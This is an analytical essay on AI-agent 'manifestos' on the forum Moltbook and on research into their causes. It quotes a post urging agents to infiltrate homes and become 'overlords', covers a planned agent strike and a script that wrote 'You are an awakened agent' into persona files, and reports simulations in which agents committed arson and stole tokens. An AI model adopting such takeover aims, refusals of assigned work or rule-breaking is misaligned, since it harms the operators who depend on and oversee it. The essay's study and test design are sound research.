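About 14 hours after "Total Purge", an agent named m0ther retold the parable of the good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past an injured man and a despised outsider stops to help. m0ther compared this with agents who publish "manifestos about power, influence, new world orders", and suggested judging them by whether they stop for someone who is struggling. The phrase "new world orders" points to Shellraiser, who had used it to sell a token. The parable works well as an answer to someone who wants power, but less well as an answer to a demand for freedom, because an agent could help everyone it met and still object to being owned.

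Jerico posted "Why I do not need to prove anything" on 2 February, after three of the Awakening posts. Jerico's main charge is that "the agents who post manifestos have no systems they built." That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether their demands are right. Jerico also claimed to have watched other agents build quiet reputations "over months", but the site had been open for only five days.

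In "Moltbook is Broken", posted on 31 January, Mr_Skylight argued that the site's voting system rewarded reaction over usefulness and so produced "villain monologues instead of artifacts". It proposed limits on voting speed, a separate trustworthiness score, and a rule that anyone announcing a new order should attach something others could test, such as working code. That rule suits boasts better than moral claims, because code could not show that agents deserve to choose their own goals.

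Accounts that criticise manifestos need the same scrutiny as accounts that post them. Mr_Skylight's post, Clawd_RD's list of top posts and TommyToolbot's warning about manifestos all went up within two minutes of one another, along with two unrelated posts from the snapshot. One operator could have been behind the three critical posts, but the site could also have slowed down and then published a backlog. Alexander quoted several agents telling others to stop philosophising and ship software. One of them was coalition_node_039, whose name fits the largest batch of similarly named accounts that Li found, which had 167 members.

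Criticism of the manifestos could also serve as advertising. Shipyard complained about "manifestos about destroying humanity" in a post promoting its own token, and presented itself as the serious alternative.

### An argument that changes sides

"NUCLEAR WAR" starts out as the most thorough rebuttal in the snapshot. An account named Cybercassi posted it less than five minutes after EnronEnjoyer's manifesto. Cybercassi's target is the idea that a nuclear war would free agents by removing humans, and it gives two reasons against this:

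1. Agents depend on human labour. Nobody else can maintain power plants or make new chips, so the hardware would fail within decades.
2. Agents depend on human requests and human data. Without them, models would train on their own output and get worse, and no one would be left to find their work useful.

Cybercassi then tells agents not to encourage a catastrophe. Up to this point, the post is a self-interested case for cooperation.

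The numbering then starts again at 1, and the author argues the opposite side. The author claims that factories are producing humanoid robots and that agents will soon be able to move into them. Until then, the author says, agents should keep humans distracted, enter their homes as appliances and "wake up as overlords". In the first half, the author objects only to the timing. Once robots can do the maintenance, the first reason for sparing humans no longer applies.

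The second reason still applies after the change, though the author seems not to have noticed. Robots could repair a power plant, but they would not replace the human requests that gave the computing its value. An agent that took this seriously would want humans to keep making requests, which is hard to reconcile with taking control of them. The restarted numbering suggests that someone joined two separate pieces of model output, which would explain the contradiction.

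A program that searched for disagreement with human extinction would count "NUCLEAR WAR" as a rebuttal. Less than five hours earlier, in "The Bandwidth Disparity", the same account had demanded only the right to post images.

### Did any agent act on a manifesto?

Alexander suggests asking whether Moltbook has real effects outside itself. His example is a religion that forbids agents to use tools on the Sabbath. The rule would be play-acting if members kept using tools in their ordinary work, but real in the sense that matters to programmers if it held up their projects one day a week. The equivalent for a manifesto would be an agent that refused work, left its operator or changed its own files because of what it had read.

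There is no known documented case of an agent refusing assigned work or leaving its operator because of a manifesto. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure changes in behaviour, and the other large studies of Moltbook count posts, comments and votes.

The closest the agents came to a plan was a proposed strike. Agents debating Marxism wondered how they could stop work when they might not exist between tasks. One of them, ClaudeAlliance, proposed striking against the companies that supply the models by switching to open-source models for 24 hours. It set a provisional date of 1 March, and two other agents, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd, offered to join. Alexander wrote that even a small strike would make him take Moltbook more seriously.

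lambpetros, in *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, includes "staged a labor strike" in a list of what agents had done by the time Meta bought the site. A passing mention like that could refer to the announcement as easily as to a strike that happened. Better evidence would be a billing record showing that one of the three agents stopped calling its usual model on 1 March and started again the next day.

Even a successful strike would have been unusual, because the agents would have kept doing their operators' work. An agent running on Claude that switched to another model would in effect have let a replacement do its job for the day.

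Alexander doubted that agents could organise anything a month ahead. The best model then available succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a person four hours, which is long enough to write a manifesto but not to build a movement. Three days in, Moltbook was already "a graveyard of abandoned projects". Most had attracted nobody but the agent that founded them. In a few cases one or two others had offered to help, with no lasting result. At the rate Alexander gives, a doubling every five months, four hours would have become about 16 by December 2026, so the lack of follow-through in February is a poor guide to what later agents would do.

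Changes to agents' files are the closest thing to a confirmed effect. The early joining script for Crustafarianism wrote the line "You are an awakened agent" into a convert's persona file, and the religion had dozens of members within days, perhaps more than a hundred. Some agents therefore probably had a line much like a manifesto's in their persona files while they did their ordinary work. But a script made the change, so it doesn't show that any argument persuaded them, and there is no record that they worked differently afterward.

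Agents do sometimes act on what they read when the request is specific. Claude_OpusPartyPooper reported that the counter on ClawdOpus45's server stood at 29, apparently the number of agents that had run the command. The figure comes from a rival and may be wrong. An agent can run a command in one step, and the Awakening posts asked for nothing like that. "The Silicon Zoo" did when it urged agents to stop performing for human observers, but agents kept posting in huge numbers.

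An agent's own report that a post changed its life is not enough evidence that it did. Alexander saw one agent thank another for a new way of working, and at first he took this for a real effect. Then he noticed that the agent giving thanks claimed it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs. No agent at the time could have worked on a question for weeks, and the software it ran on was only weeks old.

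The absence of known cases is some evidence that manifestos did not make agents stop working for their operators, because reporters would have wanted to cover such a case. A subtler effect, such as an agent becoming slightly slower to accept dull tasks, could easily have gone unnoticed.

An operator who suspects that a manifesto led an agent to refuse a task can test for this. The operator can first check the session log to confirm that the agent read the manifesto and afterwards refused a kind of task it used to accept. The operator can then restore the agent's files from before it read the manifesto and give it the same task several times, with and without the manifesto in its context. If the agent refuses about equally often either way, the manifesto was not the cause.

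## Testing what makes agents write such texts

Researchers can test what leads an agent to write a manifesto by running the agent again with one thing changed. Operators can use the same method to find out whether a manifesto changed an agent. No published experiment appears to have counted manifestos, but several have varied the likely causes, such as the persona file or the kind of work, and others have left agents without a task and recorded what they did.

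### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, from May 2026, describes the experiment closest to conditions on the forum. Researchers at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. One control agent had the default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other twelve each differed from the control in one way. Four had a different persona file, four ran on a different model, and four had a different version of AGENTS.md, a file of operating rules.

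At each wake-up, the agent received a one-line instruction, such as "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage with the platform." It then had to read the feed and comment on posts that interested it, and could also write a post of its own.

| What the researchers changed | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 92 | 11 |
| Persona file | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 |
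| Model | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 |

The persona file made the most difference. Oracle, an agent instructed in its file to speak rarely, averaged nine words, while Contrarian, instructed to argue, used one phrase of disagreement for every three sentences. A file describing a rebellious persona would therefore very probably produce rebellious posts.

The researchers measured disagreement rather than demands for freedom. Their list of disagreement phrases includes "but" and "actually", so an agent arguing about databases could score as high as one denouncing its operator. They also ran only one agent per setup, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a file from chance differences in what each agent came across that week. The comparison of models is also flawed because the control was told to follow its "SOUL.md personality", while the instruction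 for the four agents on other models did not mention that file.

The posts could still be useful. Nine of the thirteen agents used OpenClaw's unedited persona template, and each ran for about 400 sessions. Someone with the account names could read everything those nine wrote and count the manifestos. The sample would be small, though, because each agent remembers its earlier sessions, so its sessions are not independent trials.

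### Repetitive work and unexplained rejection

Complaints about work on Moltbook raise the question of whether bad working conditions can produce them. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested this by telling each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document under strict rules. They varied four things independently:

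- **The work.** A manager accepted half the agents' summaries quickly, with specific feedback. The other agents had to revise five or six times because the manager kept rejecting adequate work without saying what was wrong.
- **The pay.** Agents learned that pay was equal, or that it depended on performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-operated system.
- **The manager's tone.** It was either respectful or curt.
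- **The stakes.** Half the agents learned that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

That makes 32 combinations. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, or 115 per combination if spread evenly. Afterwards, each agent rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

Agents that had done the grinding work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The change was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and the manager's tone made no big difference.

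Ratings moved by about 2% to 5% of the scale. The effect was largest for Sonnet, with a reported Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of about −0.6. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a Sonnet agent from the grinding condition would express less faith than one from the light condition about two-thirds of the time.

A small shift can produce a medium-to-large d when the answers hardly vary. If Sonnet's shift was at the top of the range, it was about 0.3 points on a scale that spans six points. That equals 0.6 standard deviations only if the standard deviation was about half a point.

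Sonnet also became more favourable to labour unions, redistribution, and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. This is the nearest result to a demand for rights, and neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Pro showed it. But the researchers raised the subject, and agreeing with a statement about unions is much weaker than calling for one. "Unionize" was one of the words that best distinguished the tweets and opinion pieces of overworked agents, but the researchers had asked for those texts, and a word can distinguish one set of texts from another even if it rarely appears in either.

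It is also unclear which part of the work mattered, because the grinding condition combined repetition, rejection without reasons and a longer conversation. One Gemini agent left a note advising "Future Worker C" to look for ways to be heard, and recalled "the feeling of having no voice". This suggests that the arbitrary rejections mattered more than the repetition, though one note is not enough to establish that.

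The researchers think the agents may have taken on the persona of someone in a grinding job. If so, the result may have required a story with workers, managers and wages. An agent that met the same rejections from an automatic form checker, with no manager in the story, might have shown no change.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for their future selves, and new agents read the notes before doing light work. Notes from grinding work lowered the new agents' faith in the system too, although they rarely mentioned politics. OpenClaw agents also carry notes between sessions, so one could post a complaint because its work was rejected a week earlier, and neither its persona file nor a recent request would explain the post.

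### Whether the work changes too

Hall, Imas and Nguyen do not report whether disaffected agents performed worse or refused tasks. They raise shirking and sabotage as possibilities for later research.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about behaviour. It gave 20 models a choice between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and each model then had to do the version it picked. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices.

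For the same length of output, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. The gap was wider in more capable models. Developers train models to do tedious work, so they probably didn't intend this.

The models had no option to refuse, so the experiment shows which work they choose but not whether they would turn work down. The results are modest evidence that the demand for freedom from assigned work reflects how models behave. An agent that complains about sorting lists may be describing a real tendency to avoid such tasks, but that tendency does not show whether it wants to own itself or choose its own goals.

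### What agents do with free time

Wang and colleagues also told the models that they had free time and could write about anything. Each model wrote 20 essays, for a total of 400. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled the tone of 336 of them (84%) "contemplative". The most common subjects were memory (38 essays) and attention (28), and others included silence, imperfection and aimlessness. The researchers did not look for demands, so a few of the essays could contain them.

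The models spent their free time differently when they had a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as Mandelbrot sets, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that gave agents more time and a human to talk to. The prompt told each agent, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Agents could save memories and send messages to an operator, who normally answered only when an agent wrote first. Szeider ran each of six models three times. Each run lasted ten cycles, and each cycle started from the agent's notes on the last.

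In seven of the 18 runs, including all six runs of GPT-5 and o3, the agent gave itself a project. In one run, OpenAI's o3 invented an algorithm based on ants that leave repellent trails, wrote code for it and then found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted its own next action, got it wrong and decided to predict broader categories instead. In the remaining seven runs, including all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, the agent turned to philosophy.

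No agent asked for more capabilities, tried to persist beyond its session, or complained about its limited tools or interrupted existence. The agents had an operator to complain to and could have asked for internet access or longer runs. This is the most direct evidence so far of what agents demand without being asked.

However, 18 runs is a small sample. If agents made such demands in 15% of runs, 18 runs would still contain none about one time in 20. Each model had only three runs, which would contain none about as often even if the model's true rate were 63%. The prompt also assigned no work, so the agents could not meaningfully demand to be freed from it.

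Two copies of one model can push each other much further towards philosophy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies that began with openings as loose as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of them, the pair soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Many pairs then thanked each other, wrote about cosmic unity, and ended with emojis or silence. Neither copy could have granted a demand for freedom, and nobody else was in the conversation.

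### Constitutions, arson and stolen tokens

Simulated societies give agents something to disagree about. In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera placed agents in the video game Minecraft, where they voted on changes to a constitution that set their taxes. The researchers planted a few agents to campaign for or against the tax, and the campaigners influenced the voters. No humans took part in the argument, which was about what the agents owed their own community.

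In 2026, the startup Emergence AI ran longer simulations of five towns with ten agents each, which DigiconAsia reports lasted up to 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast each powered the agents in one town, and the fifth town mixed several models. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes more than 40 locations, including libraries and town halls. Agents had jobs and diaries, earned credits to stay alive, and could vote on rules and constitutions.

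Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports that the Claude town was the safest, while agents in the Grok town committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. A newsletter post, also titled *Emergence World*, describes Mira and Flora, a couple in the Gemini town who lost faith in its failing government. They burned down the town hall, the pier and an office tower, although the rules forbade arson, and Mira later voted for its own deletion.

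This is closer to revolt than anything in the free-time experiments, but Mira and Flora were rebelling against a government of agents. Humans appeared in their world mainly through real news from New York. Each model had only one town, so luck could also explain much of the difference between Claude and Grok.

In September 2026 the blogger snats, in *The agents, they just want to talk*, described a smaller experiment with a harsher rule. Five GPT-5.6 agents shared a folder and a supply of tokens, the fragments of text a model produces, and an agent that ran out could write no more. The prompt told the agents, "Your objective is to live as long as possible." It also told them to watch for new tasks, but none ever came.

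In the first setup, each agent began with 5,000 tokens and could draw on a common pool of 2,000 that refilled slowly. Agents raced to empty the pool, then began leaving each other notes about cooperating. In the second, each agent began with 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages in one shared file. Agents discovered that the command for drawing on the pool could also take tokens from other agents. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another, and some used the shared file to plan joint thefts. snats had allowed theft by mistake and kept it after seeing the result.

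snats describes bargaining and theft, but no call for freedom from humans. The prompt mentioned no humans, and the agents' immediate problem was that other agents could take their tokens. The trial is informal, with one transcript for each setup, so it shows what can happen and not how often.

| Setting | Was there a human to address? | What agents turned to |
|---|---|---|
| Free essays, Wang and colleagues | Only the person giving the prompt | Memory, attention, silence |
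| No task, Szeider | An operator who answered messages | Projects, self-experiments, philosophy |
| Two copies of Claude | No | Consciousness, gratitude, unity |
| Minecraft, Project Sid | No | Taxes |
| Towns, Emergence AI | Only in the news | Laws, crime, local government |
| Shared tokens, snats | No | Cooperation and theft |

In the societies where agents fought over something, they fought whoever controlled it. On Moltbook that would usually be a human, since operators hold the files and pay the bills. A simple test of this explanation would be to run the same simulated town twice, once with an elected council of agents and once with a human landlord who makes the same decisions. If agents in the landlord's town called for freedom from humans and agents in the council's town called for a new council, they would be objecting to whoever holds power, human or not.

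### Designing the missing test

A direct test would count manifestos from agents that differ in only one respect. Three conditions cover the main explanations.

| Condition | Persona file | Work before visiting the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | OpenClaw's template, unedited | Six short summaries, each accepted with a reason |
| Rebellious | The template plus "You distrust authority" | The same as neutral |
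| Overworked | The template, unedited | One summary, rejected five times without a reason |

The line added to the rebellious file doesn't mention AI, so the theme of freedom for agents has to come from somewhere else. Neutral agents write six summaries so that their conversations are about as long as those of the overworked agents.

The test could then run as follows:

1. **Build a private copy of the forum.** Researchers create the accounts, so that no owner's habits affect them. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found a weak match overall between the politics of agents and those of their owners (a correlation of 0.061), but a much closer one (0.676) in the 29 pairs where both took a clear position. Manifestos come from agents that take clear positions.
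2. **Control the feed.** Half the agents in each condition see a fixed set of ordinary posts. The other half see the same set with three manifestos added.
3. **Give an open instruction.** Each agent may post about anything, comment, or leave without writing. The instruction mentions neither rights nor feelings.
4. **Repeat the run** 200 times for each of five models, restoring the agent's files each time. With three conditions and two feeds, this makes 6,000 runs.
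5. **Set an ordinary task afterwards.** Researchers record refusals and errors, to find out whether agents that write manifestos also work differently.
6. **Code the texts blind.** Two people judge each text without knowing the model, condition or feed, and a third settles disagreements.

The reason for step 2 comes from *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). In the study, one copy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played people with 3,309 different backgrounds, while another copy tried to make their beliefs more extreme over 30 turns. The targets came to rate those beliefs as more important, offered more money and time for them, and became more willing to go to war. The effect was stronger for beliefs the target already held dear.

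An agent with a rebellious persona might respond more to manifestos in its feed than a neutral agent would, so each condition needs both a feed with manifestos and one without. Reading a post would probably affect an agent less than 30 turns of argument with a partner.

Coders need a written definition of a manifesto before they start, so that they do not count a mere complaint about rejected summaries. They will not be fully blinded, because an agent that mentions repeated rejections reveals which condition it was in. Language models could help sort the texts but should not do it alone. When Szeider had six models rate the same transcripts for signs of experience, some transcripts received scores from 1 to 9 depending on the model.

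The cost should be manageable. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on roughly 51,000 trials, although each run of an agent on a forum would involve more steps than most of their trials.

### How much a count of zero would prove

Suppose one model writes no manifesto in 200 neutral runs. If its true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

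(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The researchers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same limit whenever there are many runs and none produces a manifesto.

Even at a rate just under 1.5%, Moltbook's roughly 185,000 active agents would write about 2,800 manifestos if each made one visit. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs.

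Three practical problems can weaken the result:

- **Pooling the models.** If the 200 runs were split among five models, each would have only 40, and the limit for any one of them would rise to about 7%.
- **Near-identical runs.** Models have a temperature setting that controls how much randomness goes into their choice of words. At a temperature of zero, 200 runs may be little more than one run copied 200 times. Even at higher settings, a model may return to the same few openings.
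- **Missed manifestos.** Researchers can mix known examples into the pile to check the coders. If the coders miss one in five, the limit rises from 1.5% to 1.9%.

If the neutral agents wrote no manifestos in 200 runs, the overworked agents would have to write at least six in 200 for the difference to pass the usual 5% test of significance. If overwork raised the true rate to 5%, researchers would detect the effect about 94% of the time. At 3%, they would detect it only slightly more than half the time, and might wrongly conclude that overwork had no effect.

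### Whether the forum is itself a prompt

Even the neutral agents in this test would visit a forum built for agents, and a critic could object that the forum is itself a prompt. Its premise separates agents from humans, and the models have been trained on many science fiction stories in which machines meet in private and decide to rebel. On this view, a manifesto from a neutral agent shows only that the model recognised this kind of story.

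The studies above give the objection some support. GPT-5 built itself projects when it had no task, while GPT-5.6 hoarded and stole when its survival depended on a shared supply. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but the setting probably explains more than the version. Researchers could test the objection by adding a second forum, on home repair for instance, where humans and agents both post. If agents wrote manifestos only on the agent forum, much of the theme would be coming from the forum.

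One reply is that deployed agents will meet such settings anyway, and some will provoke them more than a forum does. *Autoreflection* describes Tom, an agent that Wikipedia blocked from editing under its bot policy. In March 2026, Tom's blog carried a complaint that the site's rules "assume a person" and that Tom could no longer answer the editors who had questioned it. Tom's instructions from its operator are unknown, but Wikipedia was not designed to draw complaints from agents, and an agent that edits public websites will keep running into rules written for people.

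The reply works for an operator, who needs to know how often an agent will write such texts in the places it will actually visit. That measurement should include the forum's influence. The reply works less well for someone who wants to know whether agents have a wish for freedom that persists across settings. A demand for autonomy would be evidence of such a wish if it recurred under different persona files, after both easy and tedious work, and on both the home-repair forum and the one for agents.

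No experiment can remove the prompt completely. Even Szeider's "do what you want" is an instruction, and it came with a description of the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which may be one reason so many of the agents explored. Researchers can only vary the wording and the setting, publish both, and report a separate rate for each combination.
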